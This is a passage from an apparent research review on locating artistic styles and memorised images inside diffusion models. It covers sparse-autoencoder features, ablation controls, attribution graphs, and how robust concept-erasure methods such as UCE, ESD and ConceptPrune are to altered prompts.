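Training also starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data can produce a different dictionary. Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE for styles and tested it thoroughly, which shows that at least one good set of directions exists. To find out whether those directions reflect the model or just that run, a researcher could train several SAEs and check whether their top features for Van Gogh have similar directions.

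*SAEmnesia* trains supervised SAEs, using concept labels to guide which features they learn. It reports a 28.4% improvement in accuracy when removing nine UnlearnCanvas objects one after another, but those tests did not cover styles. A feature trained to represent Van Gogh's style is also weaker evidence than one found without labels that the model already had a unit for that style.

Another problem is that many features may be dead, meaning that they never activate. In the first SAEs trained on FLUX, more than 99% of the features were dead, and fewer than 1,000 worked. Shabalin and colleagues traced this to the activations, which vary mostly along a few dozen directions. An SAE can reduce its loss a lot by describing those directions and ignoring the rest. After they rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally, fewer than 30% of the features were dead. In *SAeUron*, the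 SAE for styles had no dead features.

Despite the fix for FLUX, SAEs in general can still miss a style that is obvious to a viewer but changes the activations only slightly, because training to minimize reconstruction error favors large variations. So if an SAE has no feature for an artist, the model may still have a direction for that artist.

The labels are also uncertain. Shabalin and colleagues asked a vision-language model what the pictures that most strongly activated each feature had in common, then tested whether the model could use its explanation to sort other pictures. They warn that the labels may reflect something simple, such as colour. A feature labelled "Van Gogh" from its top pictures could be a feature for yellow and blue, just as the sofa unit in *GAN Dissection* turned out to respond to ceilings.

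This objection is weaker against *SAeUron*, which selects style features by comparing the same subjects in different styles, without using labels. A feature for yellow and blue could still be selected as a Van Gogh feature if no other style in the set used the same colours. Adding pictures with Van Gogh's palette but smooth brushwork would show whether the feature responds to more than colour.

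## Testing whether a single feature carries a style

Van Gogh's style may disappear when a feature is edited during generation even if that feature doesn't carry the style, so the experiment needs controls.

### The controls an ablation needs

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, starting noise and settings with and without the edit | The feature removed the style, when different noise changed the picture |
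| An equally large change to random features | The feature carries the style, when any change of that size would disrupt it |
| The same kind of edit to another style's feature | Only Van Gogh's feature removes his style, when Monet's feature removes it too |
| Several subjects and seeds | The feature works for any picture, when it works only for landscapes |
| Separate scores for the subject and for other styles | The edit removed only Van Gogh's style, when it damaged the whole picture |
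| A run through the SAE with no edit | The feature caused the change, when the SAE's reconstruction error did |

The starting noise affects an image's style as well as its layout. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), it strongly influences colour palettes and poses, whatever the prompt. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) selects seeds for the variety of styles they produce. If the edited run started from new noise, a loss of Van Gogh's yellows and blues could come from that noise rather than the edit.

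Research on language models shows most clearly why these tests need random changes for comparison. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that a large enough push in almost any direction visibly changes the output. At three depths in the model, 69–85% of random directions had little consistent effect, compared with 21–26% of the selected features. The other 15–31% of random directions did have a consistent effect, so one random direction is a poor control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses 50 random directions at one matched strength.

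Two edits that change the same number of features can differ in size. Suppose every feature's direction has length 1. Changing a Van Gogh feature's activation from 3 to −6 moves the activation vector by 9, while switching off a random feature with an activation of 0.2 moves it by 0.2. Most features are inactive at any given position, so switching off a random one usually does nothing. A fair control would move the vector by 9 in the random feature's direction, at the same positions. If the edit moves three features by 9 each and their directions are at right angles, the control should match the combined movement of 9√3, or about 15.6.

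Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, use a control of this kind. They add chosen amounts to a set of features to test whether a model can again produce a concept that an edit had suppressed. For comparison, they shuffle the same amounts and add them to an equal number of other, random features. On average, the chosen features brought concepts back more often than the random ones.

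*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) compares the largest, smallest and random activations in five diffusion transformers. Transferring the largest ones worked best in nearly all cases, but part of the advantage may be that transferring a large activation probably changes the vector more.

The last control in the table is necessary because an SAE never reproduces an activation exactly. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, avoids the problem by changing the original activation h only by the edited features' contribution:

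h′ = h − W_dec(z − z̃)

Here z and z̃ are the feature activations before and after the edit. With no edit, z̃ equals z and h′ equals h, so the reconstruction error does not affect the result. Baker also uses the same features to remove a concept from one image and insert it into another, and knew of no earlier work on diffusion models that measured both for a named concept. The concepts are objects, but a style feature should also be tested for both removal and insertion.

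### D-Scope's test on ten styles

Xu and colleagues used several of these controls in a test on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They trained 15 SAEs on layer 14 of each model, one for each combination of three kinds of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Each SAE had 18,432 features and was for general use, whereas Cywiński and Deja had trained theirs on the styles they wanted to remove.

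The test covered the ten styles that the retrained classifiers could recognise reliably. For each style, the researchers used eight pictures and Cywiński and Deja's score to choose one feature. They then generated eight subjects with five seeds each, or 40 pictures per style. They reversed the feature using Cywiński and Deja's rule, with a threshold and multiplier calculated for each style. As a control, they repeated the generation with the same prompt and noise but another style's feature, threshold and multiplier.

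The dictionary selected for each generator had the highest suppression among those that kept at least 90% accuracy both on other styles and on objects. The table also includes a more damaging dictionary for each generator.

| Dictionary | Style no longer recognised, matched feature | Style no longer recognised, mismatched feature | Other styles still recognised | Objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
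| SANA-Sprint, selected | 53.8% | 3.5% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, selected | 44.0% | 1.2% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| SANA-Sprint, more damaging | 89.0% | 49.5% | 52.6% | 57.8% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, more damaging | 86.0% | 50.7% | 50.8% | 73.5% |

The damaging dictionaries did much better than the selected ones in the first column, but much of their apparent success came from general disruption. With these dictionaries, the wrong feature also removed the style in about half the pictures (second column).

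The figures for the selected dictionaries are probably somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues chose the dictionaries using the same pictures they report results on. Among dictionaries that met the 90% requirement, suppression ranged from 19.5% to 53.8% on SANA-Sprint and from 4.0% to 44.0% on Nitro-1-PixArt. A result for one dictionary is therefore weak evidence of what another would give. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines whether, in vision encoders, ablating a feature has the same effect as ablating the matching feature from an SAE trained from a different random start.

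The results also differ greatly between styles, which the averages do not show. The next table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognised the style.

| Style | SANA-Sprint, matched | SANA-Sprint, mismatched | Nitro-1-PixArt, matched | Nitro-1-PixArt, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100.0 | 0.0 | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| Mosaic | 100.0 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| Pencil Drawing | 100.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
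| Ukiyoe | 75.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Blossom Season | 70.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Watercolor | 67.5 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Comic Etch | 12.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Pop Art | 5.0 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 2.5 |
| Red Blue Ink | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neon Lines | 2.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

Van Gogh is the only named artist among the ten. Editing the Van Gogh feature suppressed his style in all 40 pictures from SANA-Sprint and in 21 of 40 from Nitro-1-PixArt, while editing the mismatched feature suppressed it in none. This is the most direct evidence so far that one feature from a general dictionary can strongly affect an artist's style, but it covers only one artist.

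A low figure doesn't prove that a style has no feature. The strength of the edit depends on the feature's average activation, so a feature that averages 0.1 would go only from 3 to −0.3, which is hardly more than switching it off. The edit may have been too weak for Neon Lines on SANA-Sprint. This dictionary may also have no good feature for the style, or the style may be spread across several features.

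The averages are close to the 51% that Cywiński and Deja reported for styles missing from their SAE's training data. A general dictionary therefore seems to contain a usable feature for only some styles, and those styles differ between generators.

#### How much the mismatched control rules out

In every row of the table, the mismatched rate equals the classifier's error rate with no edit, so the mismatched edit seems to have had almost no effect. For example, the classifier missed Mosaic in 7.5% of the unedited SANA-Sprint pictures and in 7.5% of the pictures with another style's feature edited.

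The method makes this likely, because the edit acts only where the feature is clearly active, and the researchers chose features that are mostly inactive for other styles. If the Pencil Drawing feature is at zero throughout a Van Gogh picture, the edit doesn't change the picture. This control confirms that the features respond selectively, but it doesn't show what an equally large change in another direction would do to Van Gogh's style.

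Using the Pencil Drawing feature as the control for Van Gogh also adds little to the score for other styles, because it is the same experiment as checking that the Pencil Drawing edit spares Van Gogh pictures. A stronger control would push the activations in the Pencil Drawing direction, as far as the Van Gogh edit does and at the same positions. Xu and colleagues can already do this, because their main experiments give every direction a length of 1 and set the size of the push separately.

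The object score has a similar gap. It comes from prompts for plain objects, where a style feature is mostly inactive, and on SANA-Sprint it is 92.5% for all ten features. It doesn't show whether the cat in a Van Gogh picture is still there after the edit. A picture that lost its cat would count as a success if the classifier chose another style. The researchers show examples in which the style weakens and the cat remains, but they selected those by eye. In other examples, the classifier chose a different style even though brushwork or other traces of the original style were still visible. Complete suppression of Van Gogh on SANA-Sprint therefore means that the classifier stopped choosing his label, though traces of his style may remain.

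### Tracing a feature back to simpler ones

A feature that passes every control may still depend on simpler features earlier in the network. An SAE can't show this directly, because it describes activations at one point, and the feed-forward layers between two such points apply a nonlinear function. Mazur and colleagues address this in FLUX.1 Schnell with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a few active features:

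z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

FF(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the layer's input after an adjustment for the denoising step, z contains the feature activations, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. As in an SAE, each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The researchers used 32 transcoders in their main experiments, one for text and one for the image in each of the first 16 blocks.

They then explain one feature's activation by drawing an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the arrows are contributions:

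1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations at one denoising step.
2. Replace each feed-forward layer with its transcoder, and add back the recorded errors so that the output stays the same.
3. Hold the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the set of active features fixed.
4. Compute how much each earlier feature contributes to the target feature.
5. Repeat this for the most important earlier features, then remove the weakest nodes and arrows.

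Step 3 turns the calculation into a sum. Let h be the target feature's value just before ReLU. Then

h = b + Σ_i z_i w_i + e

where b is a constant, z_i is the activation of earlier feature i, and w_i is how much each unit of that activation adds to h. The last term, e, covers the transcoders' errors and direct contributions from the prompt and the noisy latent. As an invented example, let b be 0.2 and e be 0.3. If a pastel feature contributes 3 × 0.5 and an oil-paint feature contributes 2 × (−0.4), then h = 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.2. The pastel feature helps to activate the target, and the oil-paint feature holds it back.

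The sum is exact before the researchers remove anything, but the finished graph is incomplete. For target features in the image stream, earlier features account for 46% of the sum and errors for 30%. The graph also doesn't show why an image patch attends to a particular word, because the attention weights stay fixed.

#### The watercolour feature

Mazur and colleagues compared prompts to find a watercolour feature in block 11, then traced its sources in a graph. The graph contained five simpler components and no features for the object in the picture, which suggests that the watercolour feature doesn't depend on the subject. Two of the components respond to text, one to phrases such as "light haze" and the other to words such as "pastel-colored". The other three respond to parts of the image, including one that responds to clouds and steam and one that responds to bright, multicoloured things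 such as flags and coloured pencils.

The researchers tested these five components together by multiplying their activations for the prompt "a cat, watercolor painting". A factor of −15 weakened the style and gave a more realistic portrait of a cat. A factor of 15 gave looser washes and colours that spilled over the outlines, and the cat remained in both images.

The researchers present this as an illustration rather than a measured effect. People labelled the pictures from ten other experiments without knowing which condition each came from, but the researchers left this one out because a style has no yes-or-no criterion for success. Any painter can use watercolour, so the result doesn't show how the model represents an individual artist. Van Gogh's style might be a combination of general features, such as thick strokes, strong yellows and swirling skies, or it might include something that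 no general feature supplies.

An arrow means that one feature helps to activate another, but the first may not be part of the style that the second represents. The "light haze" feature might activate the watercolour feature only because descriptions of watercolours often mention haze. Scaling the five components changes the picture, but multiplying a haze feature by 15 could soften any picture. To test whether the five components make up the style, one could scale them for a photograph of a cat, and scale five unrelated features by the same amount for the watercolour.

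The timing of the edit also matters. In a separate example, suppressing a group of watercolour features in the text stream removed the style when done in the first two of the four denoising steps, but left the picture looking the same when done in the last two. In a larger test with cats, early suppression removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, and late suppression removed it from none of 36. The text stream accounts for 89.9% of the contributions in the graphs at the first step, but only 5.4% by the last. A researcher who edited a text feature late could therefore wrongly conclude that it had no role in the style.

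#### Measured tests on colour and reflections

The same study has better evidence for objects and colours. FLUX often makes a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for white. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three. They used eight prompts with 30 seeds each, and one person labelled the pictures without knowing which condition each came from.

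| How they chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra features | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest activation on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active alongside the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

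Without any edit, the pictures had the requested colour 36.2% of the time. The graph did best, but its lead over the features most often active alongside red was not statistically significant. The features chosen by contrast between prompts removed the red most completely and would have ranked first if the experiment had measured only redness, but they also destroyed the object in three-quarters of the pictures. This result is more important for a search for style units, because most such searches rank units by contrast between prompts.

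A test on reflections came closer to including a random control. Suppressing the main reflection feature in block 11 weakened or removed the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures and left the surface intact in 38 of those 44. Suppressing two features that ranked far lower in the graph, with the same multiplier, left all 85 pictures unchanged. This suggests that replacing the feed-forward layer with its transcoder, which every such edit requires, has no visible effect by itself. But the same multiplier makes a smaller change to a less active feature, so the two edits may not have been equally large.

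Graphs can also suggest why an addition test fails. Suppressing the dog features for a dog prompt produced a cat in one of 36 pictures. Also suppressing a text feature that inhibits cat features produced a cat in 13. The researchers note that the strengths differed between the two conditions, so the text feature may not explain the whole increase. Still, adding a Van Gogh feature to a photograph might fail because other features inhibit the style, even if it is the right feature.

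### A whole-layer offset for one artist

An artist's style can also come from a change to a whole layer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, trained a small network to change the activations h_t at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the narrowest part of its U-Net:

h_t ← h_t + w · f(h_t, t)

Here f is the small network, t is the denoising step and w sets the strength of the change. Each artist had a separate version of the network, trained on 500 to 1,800 of the artist's works. The training objective was the usual noise prediction, and the prompt was always "A painting", so the network had to learn the artist's style from the pictures. After 10 or 20 passes through the data, the results for Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir looked similar, but after 200 they were clearly different.

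For Van Gogh, the pictures had a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 9.46, compared with 11.97 for ordinary Stable Diffusion. Textual Inversion, which learns a new word vector for the style, did better, at 7.67. The offset scored highest on a measure meant to detect copying, at 0.988 compared with 0.257 for Stable Diffusion. However, that measure rises when fewer generated pictures resemble the real ones, so a high score could also mean that the pictures look less like Van Gogh's work.

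The offset can change every coordinate of the layer, and its direction can vary because it depends on the current activations. The method doesn't involve finding a unit that represents Van Gogh, so it shows that controlling an artist's style doesn't require a style neuron or a style feature. It is much weaker evidence about how the original model represents Van Gogh, because the small network learned from hundreds of his works and may have added information that the model didn't have.

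Lee and colleagues plotted the bottleneck activations for 500 works by Van Gogh and 500 by Monet, and the two groups formed separate clusters at four levels of noise. This is some evidence that the layer already distinguishes between artists. However, the two artists also painted different subjects, which could separate the clusters even if the layer had no information about style.

Xu and colleagues compared single features with unrestricted directions, using 1,000 edits to colours, materials and other attributes, such as making a table wooden. They computed the unrestricted direction by subtracting the average activation over the original table from the average over a wooden one. Averaged over 15 dictionaries, a single feature achieved 79% of that direction's improvement on SANA-Sprint and 69% on Nitro-1-PixArt. On SANA, the slower model behind SANA-Sprint, it achieved 82%. For each edit,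 they chose the strength that gave the best reported score, so these are best-case figures for both methods.

One feature can therefore largely account for a simple attribute, but an artist's style may involve many attributes. A researcher could check this by training an SAE on the bottleneck and expressing the Van Gogh offset in terms of the SAE's features. If one feature accounted for most of the offset, the two approaches would lead to the same conclusion about what carries the style. If the offset were spread across hundreds of features, switching off any one of them would probably leave most of the style in place.

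## Whether removing a style shows where it is stored

If Van Gogh's style disappears when a researcher removes certain units, the model needed those units to produce his style from the tested prompts. But the units may not have stored the style. They might store a memorised painting, do something that many artists' styles depend on, or be part of how the model usually connects the artist's name to the style. The table shows what to expect in each case when the units are off. An altered prompt is one that somebody has changed to bring the style back.

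| What the units do | Title of a Van Gogh painting | New subject in his style | Monet's style | Altered prompt for Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold his style, which is nowhere else | Style gone | Style gone | Unchanged | Style gone |
| Hold a memorised painting | Painting gone | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Serve many artists | Style gone | Style gone | Weaker | Style gone |
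| Form the usual route to his style | Style gone | Style gone | Unchanged | Style returns |

All the explanations in the table predict a large change in the first column, so telling them apart requires results from the other columns. ConceptPrune's removal scores come entirely from the first column, because Chavhan and colleagues tested the method on prompts that gave a painting's title followed by the artist's name.

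### Memorised images and single neurons

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons behind such copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 prompts that earlier researchers had found to produce them. Some prompts give verbatim copies, which match the training image. Others give template copies, which repeat its composition but vary some details. The method, NeMo, searches the value neurons in the seven cross-attention layers of the U-Net's downsampling path and middle:

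1. Compare the model's first noise predictions for different seeds. A memorised prompt leads to the same image from any starting noise, so its predictions are unusually alike.
2. Find the neurons whose activations for this prompt differ most from their activations for ordinary prompts, and switch them off. Add more neurons until the predictions are no longer unusually alike.
3. Switch the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time. Keep only those whose return brings back the copying.

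LocoGen's ranking of style neurons has no equivalent of step 3. That step reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for a verbatim copy and from 674.5 to 21 for a template copy. Most of the neurons with unusual activations were therefore unnecessary for the copying, but a ranking by activation alone would have included them.

Switching off the neurons that NeMo found lowered the median similarity between verbatim copies and their training images from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Switching off a single neuron was enough for 28 of the prompts, and five or fewer were enough for two-thirds of the verbatim copies. Two neurons in the first layer accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. One is associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, so even these neurons aren't specific to single images. Template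 copies tended to involve more neurons, and about a third involved 50 or more.

This is better evidence that single neurons can be important than any of the work on styles in cross-attention. It also weakens the argument that the axes of value neurons are arbitrary, because one neuron would rarely matter so much if training had left the axes pointing in random directions. At least a few of them seem to line up with something the model learned.

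Hintersdorf and colleagues think that the neurons trigger the copying of the images and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional and feed-forward layers, carry it out. They don't claim that the neurons contain the images.

### The dispute over local memorisation

All five people who wrote *Finding NeMo* later worked on *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), which challenged the idea that memorisation is local. The researchers removed memorised images with NeMo or with a pruning method based on the Wanda score, then searched for altered inputs that would produce the same images again. The table gives the percentage of memorised images that the model still copied in at least one of ten attempts.

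| Model and method | Original prompts | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda pruning | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda pruning | 0% | 53% |

The researchers checked whether the inputs found by the search carried the images themselves, which would let any model produce them. They ran the same search for images that the model had not memorised, and it produced almost no copies. The pruned models must therefore have kept much of what they needed to reproduce the memorised images.

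Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation isn't local at all. They found 100 widely scattered inputs that all led to one image, and the activations these inputs caused differed about as much as the activations for 100 different memorised images. This is weak evidence for the value layers. A value neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoded prompt, so scattered inputs will cause scattered activations whatever the model has memorised. The researchers also compared activations only at the first denoising step, when the picture has hardly begun to form.

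Their results on weights are harder to dismiss. When they applied the Wanda method to different inputs for the same image, the selected sets of weights overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. Pruning 10% of the weights instead of 1% stopped the copying but badly damaged the model's other pictures. Fine-tuning the whole model left only 2% of the images recoverable, with no loss of general picture quality.

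NeMo seems to have found the neurons through which the original caption triggers the image. Other inputs can produce the same image through other neurons. The image itself could still be stored in a small part of the network that neither method examined, but these experiments provide no evidence of that.

### Whether memorised paintings explain the results on styles

This explanation is a serious possibility for ConceptPrune because both it and the Wanda method that stopped the copying cut weights in W₂, the second feed-forward matrix, and choose them with nearly the same score. Part of ConceptPrune's drop in similarity may therefore come from the model no longer copying paintings.

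ConceptPrune chose its weights using prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", which name no painting. A weight that only helped to reproduce *The Starry Night* probably wouldn't have stood out, unless the artist's name alone makes the model draw on his best-known works. The example pictures of cats without brushstrokes also suggest that the model lost more than the ability to reproduce one painting, but the scores don't measure this.

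LocoGen's result for Dalí is less likely to have come from switching off memorisation neurons. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that the value layers in the U-Net's upsampling path barely affect copying, and LocoGen searched for style neurons only in two layers of that path.

However, famous paintings may differ from the images in these tests, which include podcast covers and phone cases. A model's training data probably includes many photographs, crops and parodies of *The Starry Night* with different captions, so the model may reproduce the painting differently from an image that always had the same caption.

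Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that a model should still be able to generate cars after a memorised photograph of a car is removed. Similarly, if ConceptPrune had removed only memorised paintings, the model should still be able to apply Van Gogh's style to new subjects.

### Units that serve several artists

A unit could also be necessary for Van Gogh's style without being specific to it. The most direct check is to remove one style and measure how well the model still produces the others. Removing a style with *SAeUron* barely affected other styles, which suggests that styles don't always share units, at least when they are easy to tell apart.

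Lu, Kriplani and colleagues measured damage more broadly in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, one concept at a time, and averaged the results over ten objects and three art styles. They also searched for inputs that would bring back the erased concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept.

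| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, U-Net | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts. The ones that resist the search best also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. This would happen if concepts relied on many of the same parts of the model, because removing one thoroughly would then damage others.

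The removal methods could still cause the damage to other concepts. Gradient ascent trains the model to become worse at the concept being removed, and Task Vector fine-tunes the U-Net towards that concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Neither method identifies the units that matter most to the concept, so either might cause damage by changing weights unnecessarily. The averages also combine objects with styles, so they can't show how much removing Van Gogh's style degrades Monet's.

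More selective methods suggest that some of the damage is avoidable. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, a version of ESD that only sets weights to zero removed Van Gogh's style by changing about one weight in 100,000. Its Fréchet Inception Distance on COCO captions was 15.08, almost the same as the 15.01 for ordinary ESD. But as with ConceptPrune, this test doesn't cover paintings.

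The same study compared cutting individual weights with switching off whole neurons, though only for nudity. Switching off the neuron most associated with nudity in each examined layer raised the distance from 14.32 to 17.31, whereas cutting selected weights gave 13.60. Whole neurons may therefore serve more concepts than their individual connections do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the neurons were chosen by their activations and the weights by training them for the task.

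To measure sharing between artists, a researcher could remove each artist's style in turn and score every other style separately. An average score could hide severe damage to one style, such as Sisley's after Monet's is removed.

### Styles that return

Chavhan and colleagues tested whether altered prompts could bring back Van Gogh's style after different methods had removed it. The middle column of the table counts the pictures for which a classifier ranked Van Gogh first, and the last column counts those for which it ranked him in the top three.

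| Method | Van Gogh first | Van Gogh in top three |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 2% | 24% |
| ESD | 32% | 76% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56% | 90% |
| Concept Ablation | 77% | 92% |
| UCE | 94% | 100% |

UCE gives the clearest result because it edits the weights of the cross-attention layers. The style returned in 94% of the pictures, so the edits had changed how the model responds to the artist's name but left its ability to imitate him largely intact.

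*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* compares the original model with one that ESD has edited, and labels the neurons whose activations fell most as concept neurons. Altered prompts made these neurons active again, and the neurons were more sensitive to the alterations than others were. The same happened for Van Gogh's style, nudity and churches. ESD had therefore stopped the usual input from activating the neurons but had not disabled them.

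ConceptPrune is different because it sets weights to zero, and they stay at zero whatever the prompt. If Van Gogh's style returns in a pruned model, it must come through the remaining weights. The top-three figure of 24% suggests that these weights can still produce the style, but it is weak evidence because some of those pictures may contain traces of style that the pruning never removed, and a classifier may list Van Gogh third for a picture that doesn't look much like his work.

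The low figure of 2% does not prove that the style is gone either, because a search can miss an input that still produces it. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026), a newer test of pruned models, found that erased concepts can return without retraining or additional data.

Cutting different weights can also remove a style, which is another reason to doubt that the style was stored only in the weights removed. ConceptPrune cuts feed-forward weights, while the pruning version of ESD cuts only cross-attention weights, mostly in the value matrices. On 50 test prompts for Van Gogh, the ESD version kept him out of the classifier's top three every time, and altered prompts returned him to the top three in only 10% or 14% of cases, depending on the type of search. Because the two methods cut separate sets of weights, the success of one can't show that the style was stored only in the set it cut. A more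 natural interpretation is that both sets are necessary to produce the style.

### Avoiding a style and losing it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can stop generating a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model can still produce it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes less likely to produce the concept whatever the prompt.

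In one of their tests, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model completes the picture. With UCE, the erased concept was recognisable in 42.7% of pictures after five steps by the original model, compared with 4.4% for ordinary prompts. In one example, a Van Gogh re-emerged. With gradient ascent, the concept was recognisable in only 1.1% of pictures after five steps. With STEREO, it never appeared from ordinary prompts, but it appeared in 3.2% of pictures after five steps by the original model and in 21.2% after ten.

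Results for UCE fit the idea that its edit mainly blocks the start of the route. If the style takes shape in the middle of generation, as Tinaz and colleagues found, the edited model must have added much of it after step five. Starting at step ten gives weaker evidence about what the edited model can do, because more of the style may already have been in the latent by then.

The researchers also hid part of a picture and asked each edited model to fill it in. The model edited with Task Vector had resisted the search for altered inputs, but it still completed recognisable versions of *The Starry Night*. It might have memorised that painting and be unable to apply the style to anything else. It could also have continued the brushstrokes visible around the gap. A better test of style would hide part of a picture that Van Gogh never painted and show the model only a plain region of it.

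### Where to edit and where tracing points

Research on language models gives a more general reason to distinguish where an edit works from where information is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they used causal tracing to score how much each layer helped restore the right answer. They then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and measured how well each edit worked.

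The tracing score hardly predicted whether an edit would succeed, which suggests that facts are not easiest to change where tracing locates them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for this kind of edit, the correlation between the tracing score and success was slightly negative (−0.13). Edits worked well in nearly all the layers tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

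Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, which is closer to removing a style. Across all their editing tasks and methods, the tracing score explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance. They write that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They suggest that a transformer gathers information gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what is in others.

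The same caution applies directly to image models, because Basu and colleagues used the same kind of causal tracing on them. Their results are mixed. In the U-Net, LocoEdit weakened styles by editing cross-attention layers, which tracing had mostly not identified. In the text encoder, however, editing worked only in the layer that tracing had identified.

Image models may behave differently from language models. Hase and colleagues tested two language models on short factual prompts and caution that results may differ for other kinds of knowledge. GPT-J receives its prompt once, at the input, so a later edit can override everything before it. Stable Diffusion's U-Net receives the encoded prompt again in every cross-attention layer and at every denoising step. If an edit removes the style in one layer, later layers may restore it, so the choice of layer could matter more than it did for facts.

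Repeating the experiment with artists would show how much of the finding carries over. The researcher would trace and edit every layer for a few hundred artists, then compare artists within each layer. Comparing only the layers' averages wouldn't be enough, since some layers may be easier to edit whichever artist is being removed. If tracing shows where a style is stored, editing a layer should remove styles with high tracing scores there more easily than styles with low ones.
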